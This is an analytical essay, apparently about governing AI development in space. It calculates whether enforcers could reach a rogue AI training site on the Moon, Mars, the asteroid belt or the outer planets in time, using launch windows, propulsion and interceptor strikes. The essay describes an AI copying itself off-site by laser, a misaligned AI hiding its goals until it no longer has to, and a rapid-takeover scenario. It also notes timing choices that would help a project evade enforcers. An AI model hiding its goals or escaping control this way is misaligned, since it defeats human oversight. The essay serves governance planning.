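Forrest Landry, who has written about the dangers of settling Mars, doubts that anyone could control a distant society by signal. He expects the technologies of Earth and Mars to diverge until neither planet knows what weapons the other has, which would give each a reason to strike first. His argument rests on the general claim that a controller whose signals are limited to the speed of light can never fully constrain every fast, self-reinforcing process on another planet. Critics have disputed his forecast of war. One pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia took months for much of their history, and this didn't make Australians want to attack. Landry replied that technology changed far more slowly then.

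The general claim is right about a controller who has to see an event before responding to it. An event on Mars that lasts less than six minutes is over before any response from Earth could arrive, and in the belt the same is true of anything shorter than about 20 minutes. But training a model takes much longer. Even at Neptune, the 145-day run would last more than 400 times as long as a signal's round trip to Earth. Light lag alone would keep enforcers from responding in time only in the Oort cloud, or against something much quicker than training, such as an AI that is already dangerous and copies itself to other machines.

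Even then, a rule built into local hardware need not wait for the controller. A household circuit breaker cuts off a dangerous current in a fraction of a second without asking the power company. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly point out that a limit built into an AI chip can work without a trusted network connection. An expiring licence is one such rule, and regulators can tighten it at each renewal as AI methods improve.

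However, a circuit breaker responds only to the faults its designers anticipated, while Landry's claim covers every possible process. A limit on training would not stop someone from using a finished model they had brought along, or a new method that needed only a few chips. Enforcers could station something more adaptable at the site, such as a guardian AI, but they would have to trust it to act without direct supervision.

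Landry's worry about technologies drifting apart matters more here than the delay. As long as all advanced chips come from Earth, regulators can build the rule into them before they leave. A settlement with its own chip factory could make chips without the rule, and regulators on Earth could not stop it by refusing a licence.

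## How long spacecraft take to reach each part of the solar system

If enforcers cannot stop a distant site by signal, they have to send a ship. With present engines and a ship ready to go, the wait for a launch (W) and the journey (J) together take between nine months and three years for Mars and most of the asteroid belt. They take more than thirty years for Neptune by the route that uses the least fuel.

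### The cheapest route

Spacecraft coast for most of the way to another planet. A ship on the launch pad is already circling the Sun at Earth's speed, about 30 km/s. If it fires its engine in the direction of Earth's motion, its path stretches into an ellipse that reaches farther from the Sun. The ellipse that needs the least fuel, called a *Hohmann transfer*, just touches Earth's orbit at one end and the target's orbit at the other. NASA's *Chapter 4*, a lesson on trajectories, uses the flight to Mars as its example.

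An object whose average distance from the Sun is a AU takes a^1.5 years to go round once. For a target r AU from the Sun, the average distance of the transfer ellipse is (1 + r)/2, and the ship flies half of the ellipse:

years = 0.5 × ((1 + r)/2)^1.5

For Mars, at 1.52 AU, this gives 259 days. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) derives the same figure. The 18-month journey in the first section's invented example would be right for a site about 3.2 AU from the Sun, in the outer asteroid belt.

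The ship also has to leave at the right time. If it goes too early or too late, it reaches the planet's orbit while the planet is somewhere else, as NASA JPL's *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows* shows. A *launch window* is a period, usually a few weeks, when the positions suit a cheap trip. It comes round again each time Earth, which moves faster, laps the target:

years between windows = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/r^1.5)

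| Destination | Minimum-energy flight | Longest wait for a window | Longest wait plus flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 259 days | 780 days | 2.8 years |
| Ceres | 1.3 years | 467 days | 2.6 years |
| Jupiter | 2.7 years | 399 days | 3.8 years |
| Saturn | 6.1 years | 378 days | 7.1 years |
| Uranus | 16 years | 370 days | 17 years |
| Neptune | 31 years | 367 days | 32 years |

Mars has the longest wait between launch windows because it moves nearly as fast as Earth, so Earth takes more than two years to catch up with it. Neptune hardly moves in a year, so Earth is back in the right position soon after completing one orbit. With the longest possible wait, enforcers would reach Ceres sooner than Mars, although Ceres is much farther away. The average wait is half as long, and they would then reach Mars slightly sooner, in 1.8 years including the wait, compared with 1.9 for Ceres. A ship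 can leave for the Moon on almost any day.

### What spacecraft have done

| Destination | Spacecraft | Flight time | On arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Apollo 11 (1969) | 3 days | entered orbit, then landed |
| Mars | Perseverance (2020–21) | 203 days | landed |
| Ceres | Dawn (2007–15) | 7.4 years, including 14 months at the asteroid Vesta | entered orbit |
| Jupiter | Juno (2011–16) | 4.9 years | entered orbit |
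| Jupiter | Europa Clipper (launched 2024) | 5.5 years, due in April 2030 | will enter orbit |
| Jupiter | New Horizons (2006–07) | 1.1 years | flew past |
| Saturn | Cassini (1997–2004) | 6.7 years | entered orbit |
| Neptune | Voyager 2 (1977–89) | 12 years | flew past |
| Pluto | New Horizons (2006–15) | 9.5 years | flew past |

Beyond Mars, every craft in the table that stopped at its destination took longer than the minimum-energy time, while every craft that flew past took much less. No spacecraft has stopped at Uranus, Neptune or Pluto.

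The heavier probes took long routes because their rockets could not send them directly. Juno came back past Earth two years after launch, and Cassini passed Venus twice, then Earth and Jupiter. On each pass, the planet's gravity pulled the craft along and added to its speed around the Sun, a technique called a *gravity assist*. This lets a rocket send a much heavier craft but often makes the trip much longer, according to the *Online Astronomy eText*. Dawn took a long time because its ion engines, which ran for almost six years in total, push very gently.

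Gravity assists can also shorten a trip. NASA explains that Voyager 2 left Earth on a path that would have brought it back towards the Sun if Jupiter had not been there. Jupiter's gravity sent it on to Saturn, and it then passed Uranus and reached Neptune in well under half the minimum-energy time. But enforcers could not count on such help, because Jupiter is in the right position to send a ship towards Neptune only about every 13 years. A ship that just missed the chance might do better to take a slower route.

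### Why stopping costs so much fuel

Engineers measure the difficulty of a trip by its *delta-v*, the total change of speed that the ship's engines must produce. Leaving low Earth orbit for Ceres takes 4.9 km/s on the route that needs the least delta-v. The ship arrives moving about 4.9 km/s slower than Ceres, and unless it fires its engines again, it will drift past and fall back towards the Sun. A *fly-by* of Ceres, which may end in a collision, therefore needs about half the delta-v of a *rendezvous*, in which the ship matches Ceres's motion and stays.

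A rendezvous needs much more than twice the fuel, however, because of the rocket equation:

mass at departure ÷ mass on arrival = e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed)

A good hydrogen engine has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. A ship using one has to leave Earth orbit weighing 3 tonnes for each tonne that flies past Ceres. Stopping there raises this to 9 tonnes, because the first burn must also push the fuel for the second burn.

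A ship arriving at Mars can use the atmosphere for most of its braking. Perseverance slowed down with a heat shield and a parachute, and used rockets only near the ground. Giant planets have strong gravity, which makes a short engine burn close to the planet unusually effective. Passing close to their moons can also slow a ship. Galileo saved 90 kg of propellant at Jupiter by passing close in front of Io. Asteroids have no air and little gravity, so a ship has to do all its braking there with its engine.

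The fuel a ship needs to stop grows quickly with its speed. A ship that uses 8.8 km/s to leave Earth orbit instead of 4.9 km/s is moving just fast enough to escape the Sun, and it reaches the distance of Ceres in 174 days instead of 473. But it passes at about 20 km/s, and to stop one tonne it would have to arrive carrying roughly 100 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel. With chemical rockets, enforcers could hit a site in the asteroid belt after six months, but they could not land an inspector there for well over a year.

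### Refuelling chemical rockets in orbit

A rocket uses most of its fuel to reach Earth orbit, but it can go much farther if other rockets refill its tanks there. SpaceX designed Starship to be refuelled in orbit. Kingdon (2025), in *3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship*, calculates that a refuelled Starship could reach Mars in 90 days if it left in April 2033 or July 2035. The departure burn would be about 4.6 km/s, compared with about 3.6 km/s for a 180-day flight in 2033.

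The difficulty is slowing down at Mars. On the 2035 flight, the ship would approach at 9.7 km/s, slow to 6.9 km/s with its engines, and lose the rest of its excess speed in the atmosphere. Kingdon says his simple heating model cannot show whether the ship would survive. The next similarly low-energy 90-day route is in 2048. In *Missions to Mars with the Starship Could Only Take Three Months*, he told Universe Today that Starship could reach Mars in about three months in any launch window, but it might hit the atmosphere too fast.

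SpaceX had announced flight times to Mars of 140 days in 2029, 90 in 2033 and 80 in 2035. In *About feasibility of SpaceX's human exploration Mars mission scenario with Starship*, Maiwald, Bauerfeind and colleagues (2024) modelled these flights and found that each would take over 30 days longer than announced. They found no feasible way to carry out SpaceX's crewed plan, partly because of the supplies a crew needs and the power needed on the surface. An enforcement ship without a crew would avoid much of that trouble. Their finding that Starship could land at least 100 tonnes on Mars in every launch window matters more for such a ship.

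All of this helps less in the asteroid belt, where a fast ship has no air to brake in. Kingdon assumes an empty ship of 100 tonnes, 1,500 tonnes of propellant and, in his cautious case, an exhaust speed of about 3.6 km/s. Under those assumptions, a single Starship could send about 47 tonnes past Ceres in 174 days. To stop there, it could carry only about 10 tonnes and would take 473 days. Ceres also has a tilted orbit, so reaching it takes extra fuel, which might eliminate even the 10-tonne payload. Enforcers would do better to release a smaller craft with its own engine after the first burn and leave the 100-tonne hull behind, though they would then need more launches.

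Starship first reached orbit in September 2026. In November it spent 22 hours in orbit and returned to the arms of its launch tower, but its booster was lost, according to Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026). SpaceX has not yet moved fuel between ships in space. The closest it has come is a 2024 transfer between tanks inside a single ship, according to Jones's *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026).

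Kingdon estimates that filling one crewed ship takes 15 tanker flights at 100 tonnes each. *Project Lyra* (2023), a study of how to chase an object from another star, assumes 150 tonnes a flight and needs eight launches, after which the ship could send up to about 170 tonnes to Jupiter. The number for the lunar version of Starship is still unknown, according to Dinner's *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026). Turyshev cites a March 2026 government audit that projected more than ten tankers for that mission. The work would start over 200 days before the crew left, with a target of about six days between tankers.

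These launches add to W. Launched six days apart, Kingdon's 15 tankers take three months. At five launches a year, the most Starship has managed so far, they would take three years. Enforcers who wanted to use the next window would have to start filling the ship long before it opened.

### Engines that run all the way

Ships could avoid launch windows almost entirely if their engines could run for the whole trip. A ship that speeds up for the first half of the distance, turns round and slows down for the second half needs a time of

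time = 2 × √(distance ÷ acceleration)

and its delta-v is the acceleration multiplied by that time. The table uses 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object on Earth, and a hundredth of it. It ignores the Sun's gravity and the motion of the planets, which matter little at these speeds.

| Distance | Time at 0.01 g | Delta-v at 0.01 g | Time at 1 g | Delta-v at 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 28.6 days | 240 km/s | 2.9 days | 2,400 km/s |
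| 2 AU (the asteroid in the opening case) | 40 days | 340 km/s | 4 days | 3,400 km/s |
| 4.2 AU (Jupiter at its nearest) | 59 days | 500 km/s | 6 days | 5,000 km/s |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 157 days | 1,300 km/s | 16 days | 13,000 km/s |

With a sustained acceleration of even 0.01 g, which a passenger would hardly feel, enforcers could reach Ceres in 38 to 56 days whenever they chose to leave. They could reach Neptune in about five months, because quadrupling the distance only doubles the travel time.

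No ship can come close to this. A refuelled Starship with a small payload can produce a little under 10 km/s of delta-v, about a twenty-fifth of what the trip across 1 AU needs. Higher exhaust speeds would reduce the fuel needed but require enormous power. If the exhaust leaves at 240 km/s, an engine has to put about 12 kilowatts into it for every kilogram of the ship. Turyshev assumes in his examples that a power plant weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, so the plant alone would weigh about 120 times as much as the whole ship is allowed to.

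### Nuclear engines

Two kinds of nuclear engine could fill part of the gap. A nuclear thermal rocket uses a reactor to heat hydrogen, which it expels through a nozzle. A nuclear electric rocket uses a reactor to generate electricity for ion thrusters like Dawn's. Turyshev compares their fuel needs with those of a chemical engine for a delta-v of 10 km/s, roughly what a rendezvous with Ceres requires. Squaring his ratios gives the figures for 20 km/s.

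| Engine | Exhaust speed | Tonnes at departure per tonne on arrival, 10 km/s | The same, 20 km/s | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.4 km/s | 9.6 | 93 | in use |
| Nuclear thermal | 8.8 km/s | 3.1 | 9.7 | fuel tests on the ground |
| Electric | 29 km/s | 1.4 | 2.0 | in use at a few kilowatts; reactor-powered version planned |

The thermal engine's main advantage is thrust. Its thrust-to-weight ratio is about 10,000 times that of electric engines, according to *Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations*, a page by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, about its own DRACO programme. DRACO began in 2020 and aimed to fly a nuclear thermal rocket in 2027. NASA's proposed 2026 budget cancelled the agency's work on both kinds of nuclear engine, according to Machi's *Proposed NASA Budget Zeros Out Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Tech*, and DARPA ended DRACO in mid-2025.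 Fuel tests continue, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NASA tests nuclear space tech*.

DARPA cancelled its DRACO nuclear rocket mainly for economic reasons. Once launches became cheaper, the gain in efficiency no longer seemed worth the huge cost of development, an official explains in Breaking Defense's *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project roars no more* (2025). That makes sense for cargo that can travel slowly, because cheap launches can supply the extra fuel. It is less convincing for enforcers in a hurry, because at 20 km/s a chemical ship needs almost ten times as much mass in orbit as a nuclear one, and each extra tanker takes time to fly.

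NASA then turned to nuclear electric propulsion. In March 2026 it announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom (SR-1), which would carry three helicopters to Mars and, on the way, run the first deep-space test of this kind of propulsion. NASA finished a major design review in October and plans to launch in late 2028.

SR-1's trip would take about a year, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026), which is longer than the minimum-energy flight. Its reactor would produce a little over 20 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA Plans 'Planet-Hopping' Spacecraft Powered by Nuclear Fission*. With Turyshev's exhaust speed and engine efficiency, that gives a thrust of about 0.9 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. The reactor would run for a while after the craft left Earth orbit and then shut down, and solar panels would power the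 cruise.

Earlier programmes to build nuclear spacecraft have a poor record. The United States put a small reactor in orbit in 1965, which produced about 600 watts for 43 days. NASA has since spent over $20 billion on at least 12 such programmes. NASA blames "an execution problem" rather than the technology, so a determined coalition of governments might do better. Given that record, though, enforcers would be unwise to plan on a nuclear ship before one has flown.

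Much more power would help, up to a point. Turyshev calculates how long an electric engine must run to give a delta-v of 10 km/s to a ship that weighs 100 tonnes without its power plant and propellant. The engine must run for 343 days with 1 megawatt and 62 days with 10 megawatts. But that increase in power raises the mass of the power plant from 10 to 100 tonnes and the propellant from 45 to 81 tonnes. Because each extra megawatt makes the ship heavier, no amount of power brings the time below 31 days. The 10-megawatt ship would start with an acceleration of about 0.00016 g, roughly a sixtieth of the 0.01 g ship's, and its reactor would have to produce 500 times as much electricity as SR-1's.

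### Fusion, sails and lasers

Fusion engines could in principle provide the exhaust speed and power for trips of a few weeks within the inner solar system. But no fusion plant yet supplies electricity even on the ground, where weight hardly matters. An engine light enough to fly looks decades away, unless AI research speeds up engineering as much as the AI Futures Project expects.

A solar sail is a thin mirror that sunlight pushes along, so it needs no fuel. Japan flew a solar sail, IKAROS, past Venus in 2010. Near Earth, sunlight pushes on a square kilometre of perfect mirror with about 9 newtons. If the sail and its cargo weighed 10 tonnes, the ship would accelerate at about 0.0001 g. At Ceres the push would be nearly eight times weaker, and a sail bound outward would have little ability to slow down quickly. Sails may suit patrols that stay in the inner solar system for years, but they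 would be slow to respond to an alarm.

Lasers can push harder than sunlight, at least near Earth. *Design of a rapid transit to Mars mission using laser-thermal propulsion* (Duplay, Bao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a laser array 10 metres wide on the ground, whose beam would heat hydrogen on board a spacecraft and drive it out as exhaust. The burn would use 700 kg of propellant and last 58 minutes, and the craft would reach Mars in 45 days. In the paper's comparison for 2020, Perseverance left a month and a half before the laser-driven craft would have, and arrived three and a half months after it.

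Nobody has built such a laser array. It would push the craft only near Earth, so the craft would need another way to brake at its destination, and an asteroid has no atmosphere to slow it down. Laser propulsion may therefore suit a camera or weapon that flies past the site better than a ship that has to stop there.

### Interceptors

An *interceptor* is a craft that only has to fly past its target or hit it. At 100 km/s, it would cover 1 AU in 17 days, so it could reach the asteroid in the opening case in 35 days and Neptune in 17 months. Launch windows would hardly matter at that speed.

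Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system faster than any other craft, travels at 17 km/s and takes 102 days to cover each AU. At that speed, a trip to an Oort cloud site 3,000 AU away would take about 840 years. An interceptor at 100 km/s would take more than 140 years. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached about 192 km/s, but only by falling close to the Sun, and it loses that speed as it climbs away.

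A chemical rocket would have to weigh about 7 billion tonnes in Earth orbit to bring one tonne to 100 km/s. Electric engines need far less fuel but take too long. Turyshev's 10-megawatt ship would have to thrust for 12 years, by his formula. A realistic interceptor for the next few decades would therefore use chemical engines and fly past Ceres at about 20 km/s after 174 days.

NASA did something similar on a smaller scale in September 2022, when its DART craft hit an asteroid 160 metres wide at about 6 km/s, ten months after launch. DART steered itself for the last four hours. A one-tonne craft travelling at 20 km/s would strike with the energy of about 50 tonnes of TNT. That would probably wreck a hall of chips on the surface, but it might do little to a hall under several metres of rock, or to the far end of a solar array covering 2.6 km², the area needed there to power 100,000 H100e.

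Enforcers could call off such a strike quite late. A sideways push of 1 metre per second, ten days before arrival, would make the interceptor miss by more than 800 km. But the interceptor could collect little information about the site before it hit. At 20 km/s, it would spend less than 17 minutes within 10,000 km of its target, too little time to settle an argument about what the chips are doing. If governments wanted close pictures before they gave the order, they could send a camera a few weeks ahead of the weapon on the same kind of path. This would delay the strike by those few weeks, far less than the 27 months that a separate slow probe would take in the earlier example.

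### Building and launching the mission

All the times above assume that a suitable ship exists. Space agencies usually take years to build one. NASA chose New Horizons in 2001 and launched it a little over four years later. Perseverance took about seven and a half years from announcement to launch, even though engineers reused much of an earlier rover's design. SR-1 has a much shorter schedule, under three years, partly because NASA is reusing the power and propulsion unit it had planned for a space station near the Moon, according to Futurism's *NASA Announces Nuclear Mission to Mars by 2028*.

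Suppose the enforcers in the invented example have no ship and, after their 6-month decision, build one as fast as NASA hopes to build SR-1, in about 33 months. If a launch window opens on the day they finish, the response takes 58 months instead of 34, so they would have to notice a 60-month project within its first two months instead of its first 26. If they just missed a window, they would wait up to 15 months more, and the response would take too long even if they had noticed the project on its first day. They could save some of this time by starting to build at the first sign of trouble, and they could keep the ship for the next alarm if it turned out not to be needed.

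Keeping a ship in storage would save the time needed to build one. In September 2023 the US Space Force launched a small satellite into Earth orbit 27 hours after giving the order, using a satellite and rocket that its contractors had prepared for the test. A ship bound for the asteroid belt would take longer to leave because tankers would have to fuel it in orbit first. With 15 tankers launched six days apart, it could leave about three months after the order, or sooner if enforcers also kept fuel in orbit. In about four cases out of five, the next launch window for the belt would be more than three months away, so the tankers would not delay the ship.

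## Where in the solar system enforcers arrive too late

If a ship is ready and a launch window is open, enforcers can reach Ceres in about 16 months. That is soon enough to stop a ten-year project there but far too late to stop one that takes five months. They might still prevent some of the harm that a finished project could do, so whether they arrive too late depends partly on what they are trying to prevent.

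### Three ways to be too late

Enforcers who arrive after the development time P has passed are too late to prevent dangerous capability. They can still destroy the site, which also destroys the AI if it exists nowhere else.

Enforcers are too late to contain the AI once a copy has left the site by radio or laser. The signal travels at the speed of light, but the transmitter limits how fast it can send data. In April 2024 NASA's Psyche probe sent data by laser from about 1.5 AU at 25 megabits a second. At that rate, a 3-trillion-weight model would take 11 days to send. NASA needed a 5-metre telescope to pick up Psyche's signal, and anyone receiving a stolen or newly trained model would need something similar, along with about 38 H100s to run it. A site in the asteroid belt could therefore send its AI only to an accomplice who had prepared for it. By contrast, a description of a new training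 method might fill a few pages, which take a fraction of a second to send, and any developer with enough chips could use it.

Enforcers arrive too late to prevent physical harm if the AI can already hurt people or seize what they depend on. An AI on an asteroid that had to do this with its own machines would need energy, factories and ships, and its ships would take as long to reach Earth as the enforcers' ships take to reach the asteroid. An AI that could persuade people on Earth, or break into their computers, could start doing harm within hours of making contact.

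Enforcers may not know which of these points a project has passed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a very capable AI whose goals differed from its makers' might notice the difference and hide it until it no longer had to. A crew that captured a finished system could not trust it to tell them whether it had sent a copy away, and someone would have to search on Earth as well.

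### Would a small, distant project be dangerous?

Under MIRI's halt or the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a rogue project would be up against most of the world's economy. In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, a critic who wants to dismantle the chip industry argues that a secret team with a smarter AI than anyone else's would still have a long way to go. The critic thinks the world would be in trouble if the AI could build an invincible army of tiny robots in a basement, but if it had to build robots that build better robots, then chip factories and drones, other governments would probably notice and bomb them.

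The critic thinks this defence works better in a world with few chips or robots. Under Plan A, the secret AI could work out how to move a few percent of the licensed data centres to places that are hard to bomb, then connect itself to existing robots and drones. One of the plan's writers thinks nearly the opposite, that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more computing power, but might give a real advantage if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

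For a site in the asteroid belt, the plan's writer seems closer to the truth. The AI could not easily take over robots on Earth from there, so it would have to build its own industry, and the growth of other people's industry would matter a great deal. Suppose the site starts with a thousandth of the industrial capacity that others could use against it and doubles its capacity every year. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A has the world economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. If the economy kept growing that fast, the site would need almost 90 years to catch up. If it grew at 3% a year, as it might under a halt like MIRI's, the site would need just over ten.

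The critic's argument also assumes that bombs arrive soon after someone sees the factories, as they would on Earth. Enforcers who had just missed a launch window would need 2.8 years to reach Mars, and industry that doubled yearly would grow sevenfold in that time. For Saturn, the delay would be 7.1 years and the growth nearly 140-fold. Enforcers would have to send a force large enough for the site as it would be when they arrived, and they could only guess its size.

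It is doubtful that a remote site could double its industry every year. One reader of Plan A with long experience of industrial plants expects that factories that build more factories would take years to get running, even on extremely aggressive assumptions. Folding sheet metal, the reader says, sounds basic but is a very hard problem for machine learning. In response to a similar doubt, the AI Futures Project said that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to having robots that can build and run power plants, mines and chip factories. Even if that is right for Earth, a site on an asteroid has no suppliers and would have to make every bearing and seal itself or do without.

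Some researchers think a superintelligence would need neither much computing power nor much industry. Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to replace today's, describes the extreme case in *Foom & Doom 1*, where a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system does not care whether humans live or die. Byrnes writes that most safety researchers regard this scenario as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", but that he is much closer to agreeing with it.

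The scenario goes back to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one version, the AI then invents powerful nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, and kills everyone within days or even hours. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that his main assumptions are mostly wrong, starting with how far the brain falls short of the physical limits on efficient computing. If the brain is already close to those limits, an AI has much less room to improve itself without more hardware.

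Estimates of the hardware an AI needs vary widely. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the computing done by a human brain, commonly put at about one H100 GPU, as a good upper bound. Yudkowsky thinks a human-level AI working at human speed needs ridiculously little computing power, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is orders of magnitude above the essay's own estimate.

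Running one human-level mind is still far from overtaking the world's AI research, however. The thief with 38 H100s and a stolen model has dangerous capability within hours. But Gan's model of a pause assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power. If so, and if the open effort has 100 million H100e, the thief would need about 1,600 years to match one year of the open effort's research. A project with 100,000 chips would need about 32 years. On Byrnes's view this rule is irrelevant, because the important discovery would need hardly any chips.

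The two camps would therefore give enforcers different deadlines. If harm has to wait for industry, enforcers have extra time after P to make the journey. With two extra years, enforcers facing the 145-day project would have about as long as the 2.25-year project gives them. If the AI could do its damage with a few messages, they would have no extra time. Today's AI needs a lot of computing power to train, which favours the slower view for projects that use present methods. But governments could not be sure in advance which kind of project they faced, so dangerous capability is the safer deadline for planning, and the comparisons below use it.

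### The result by region

Suppose that detecting the work, deciding what to do and stopping it take 60 days in total. This assumption favours the enforcers, since the Medicare incident took 96 days to reach the same point even though nobody had to stop anything. Suppose also that the chips and their power supply are already at the site for some lawful purpose, so P covers only the AI work. The enforcers keep a fuelled ship ready, which takes the route that needs the least fuel and stops at its destination.

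The first three projects in the table are the earlier examples with 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000 H100e. The 10,000 H100e project waits for better methods. The ten-year project represents one that still has discoveries to make. After the 60 days, enforcers have no time left for the fastest project, 85 days for the second fastest, 762 days for the 2.25-year project and 9.8 years for the ten-year project.

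| Region | 14.5-day project | 145-day project | 2.25-year project | Ten-year project | Projects a signal could stop, if the chips obey it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | too late | in time | in time | in time | 145 days and longer |
| Moon | too late | in time | in time | in time | 145 days and longer |
| Mars | too late | too late | in time if a window opens within 503 days | in time | 145 days and longer |
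| Asteroid belt (Ceres) | too late | too late | in time if a window opens within 289 days | in time | 145 days and longer |
| Jupiter | too late | too late | too late | in time | 145 days and longer |
| Saturn | too late | too late | too late | in time | 145 days and longer |
| Uranus, Neptune, Kuiper belt | too late | too late | too late | too late | 145 days and longer |
| Oort cloud | too late | too late | too late | too late | 145 days out to about 7,400 AU; 2.25 years out to about 66,000 AU; ten years anywhere |

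The 14.5-day project would succeed even a few hundred kilometres above the enforcers, because it would finish about six weeks before they could notice it, agree on a response and stop it. The main protection against it is its size, since it needs a million chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, so the project would need about one and a half times the median. The chips would also need about 1.4 gigawatts of power, which at Ceres means some 26 km² of solar panels. Enforcers would have their best chance while the site was still under construction, but a site a hundredth of that size would be much harder to spot.

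If the project takes 145 days, enforcers can reach the Moon with 82 days to spare, but Mars takes 259 days by the route that uses the least fuel. The fast 90-day Starship flights that Kingdon calculated would arrive five days late, even if the ship left on the day governments gave the order. The laser-driven craft would take 45 days and arrive in time, if anyone built the laser. A ship that could sustain 0.01 g would cover 8.8 AU in 85 days, far enough to reach Saturn when it is near its closest to Earth, but no foreseeable engine could sustain that acceleration.

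Timing matters most for the 2.25-year project. If the alarm comes at a random point in the cycle of launch windows, enforcers have a 64% chance of reaching Mars in time and a 62% chance of reaching Ceres. Within the asteroid belt, the chance falls from about 75% at the inner edge to 42% at the outer edge. Developers who can choose when to start would do better than these figures suggest, since starting just after a window closes makes enforcers wait longest. Jupiter takes 2.7 years by the lowest-energy route, so enforcers taking that route would arrive too late whatever their launch date.

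For the ten-year project, even a ship that has just missed a launch window reaches Saturn after 7.1 years, within the 9.8 years available. Cassini's roundabout flight of 6.7 years would also have been fast enough. Reaching Uranus takes 16 years, which is too long.

Enforcers can go farther if they only want to hit the site. Take an interceptor that leaves Earth orbit just fast enough to escape the Sun, like the one that would fly past Ceres after 174 days. Its flight time to a place r AU from the Sun is

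years = 0.225 × (x + x³/3), where x = √(r − 1)

This gives travel times of 70 days to Mars, 1.1 years to Jupiter (about as long as NASA's New Horizons probe took), 2.5 years to Saturn, 6.8 to Uranus and 13 to Neptune. To stop the 145-day project, an interceptor could hit a site on Mars in time only if a launch window opened within 15 days of the decision, which would happen about once in 50 alarms. For the 2.25-year project, it would always reach Ceres in time, and would reach Mars or Jupiter in time about nine times in ten. For the ten-year project, it could reach Uranus in time but not Neptune. These figures assume that enforcers are willing to destroy a site that nobody has visited.

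The last column of the table hardly changes from one region to the next because a signal takes at most a few hours to reach anywhere out to Neptune. In the Oort cloud, the delay counts twice, since the first sign of the project takes as long to reach Earth as the order takes to go back. The column also depends on the chips obeying the order, a much stronger assumption than having a ship ready. If the regulator refused renewals by default, 30-day licences would also stop the 145-day project before anyone found it, but not the 14.5-day one.

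### How far enforcers can reach

Write K for the time that doesn't depend on distance, D + C + S, which is 60 days in the table. The farthest site that enforcers can reach in time is at a distance of

distance = speed × (P − K − W)

If the bracket is zero or negative, no speed is enough. A craft that leaves at once and flies past its target at 17 km/s, the speed of Voyager 1, could travel up to 0.83 AU in time for the 145-day project, which is far enough to reach Mars at its nearest. For the 2.25-year project, its limit is 7.5 AU, just short of Saturn.

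A ship that has to stop travels more slowly. On the way to Ceres or the outer planets, the cheapest route takes it outward by roughly 1 to 1.5 AU a year, compared with Voyager's 3.6. Its speed also changes along the way, so it is easier to turn the formula for the journey round. If t is the time left in years, a ship leaving at the right moment can get as far from the Sun as

r = 2 × (2t)^(2/3) − 1 AU

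Enforcers arrive too late to stop the 2.25-year project if it is beyond 4.2 AU, between the asteroid belt and Jupiter. For the ten-year project, the limit is 13.6 AU, between Saturn and Uranus. The kind of route that uses the least fuel cannot lead outward in less than about half a year, so the 145-day project is safe from enforcers everywhere beyond the Moon.

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the Voyager-speed craft.

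| Assumption | Limit for the 145-day project (AU) | Limit for the 2.25-year project (AU) |
|---|---|---|
| As above: 17 km/s, K of 60 days, no wait | 0.83 | 7.5 |
| Speed doubled | 1.7 | 15 |
| K halved to 30 days | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| K doubled to 120 days | 0.25 | 6.9 |
| Six-month wait for a launch | none | 5.7 |
| P doubled | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| P halved | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| K of 27 months | none | none |

Changing P has the largest effect for both projects. For the 2.25-year project, doubling P helps enforcers slightly more than doubling the speed of their ships, and for the 145-day project it helps considerably more. Changing K has a large effect for the 145-day project but little for the 2.25-year one, as long as K stays within a few months. The 27 months in the last row come from the invented example in the first section. The 2.25-year project also lasts 27 months, so enforcers would have no time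 to travel, and a faster ship would not help.

How widely each variable could plausibly range matters, as well as the effect of changing it. Interceptor speeds in the next few decades might vary by a factor of two or three. K could be anything from a few days, if someone inside the project confessed, to several years, if nobody looked at the right telescope data. P runs from hours for a stolen model to decades for a small team with no outside help. If enforcers did not know P to within a factor of ten, a better estimate of it would help them more than a better engine.

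Delay reduces enforcers' reach more when their ships are faster. The distance the 0.01 g ship can cover grows with the square of the time left, so if K grew from 60 days to 90, its limit for the 145-day project would drop from 8.8 AU to 3.7. That extra month of argument would put Saturn and Jupiter out of reach. Halving the ship's acceleration instead would lower the limit only to 4.4 AU.

The builders have to travel too. If enforcers notice their launch, the two travel times cancel out, but the enforcers leave one launch window later unless governments can agree within the few weeks before the first window closes. Enforcers who leave a window later arrive in time only if assembly and training together take longer than the interval between windows, which is 780 days for Mars, 467 for Ceres and 367 for Neptune. With six months of assembly and a 145-day training run, the builders need 328 days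 and finish before enforcers arrive everywhere beyond the Moon. If they needed a year more, they would still finish in time on Mars, but not at Ceres or on any planet beyond Mars. Neptune would then be a worse choice for them than Mars, as long as enforcers were willing to follow them on a 31-year flight.

### Projects of middling speed

If K stays at 60 days and ships take the route that uses the least fuel, a ship sent to a given destination never arrives in time when the project is shorter than a certain length, and always does when it is longer than a second, greater length. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the next launch window opens.

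| Destination | Ship never in time if P is below | Ship always in time if P is above |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 63 days | 63 days |
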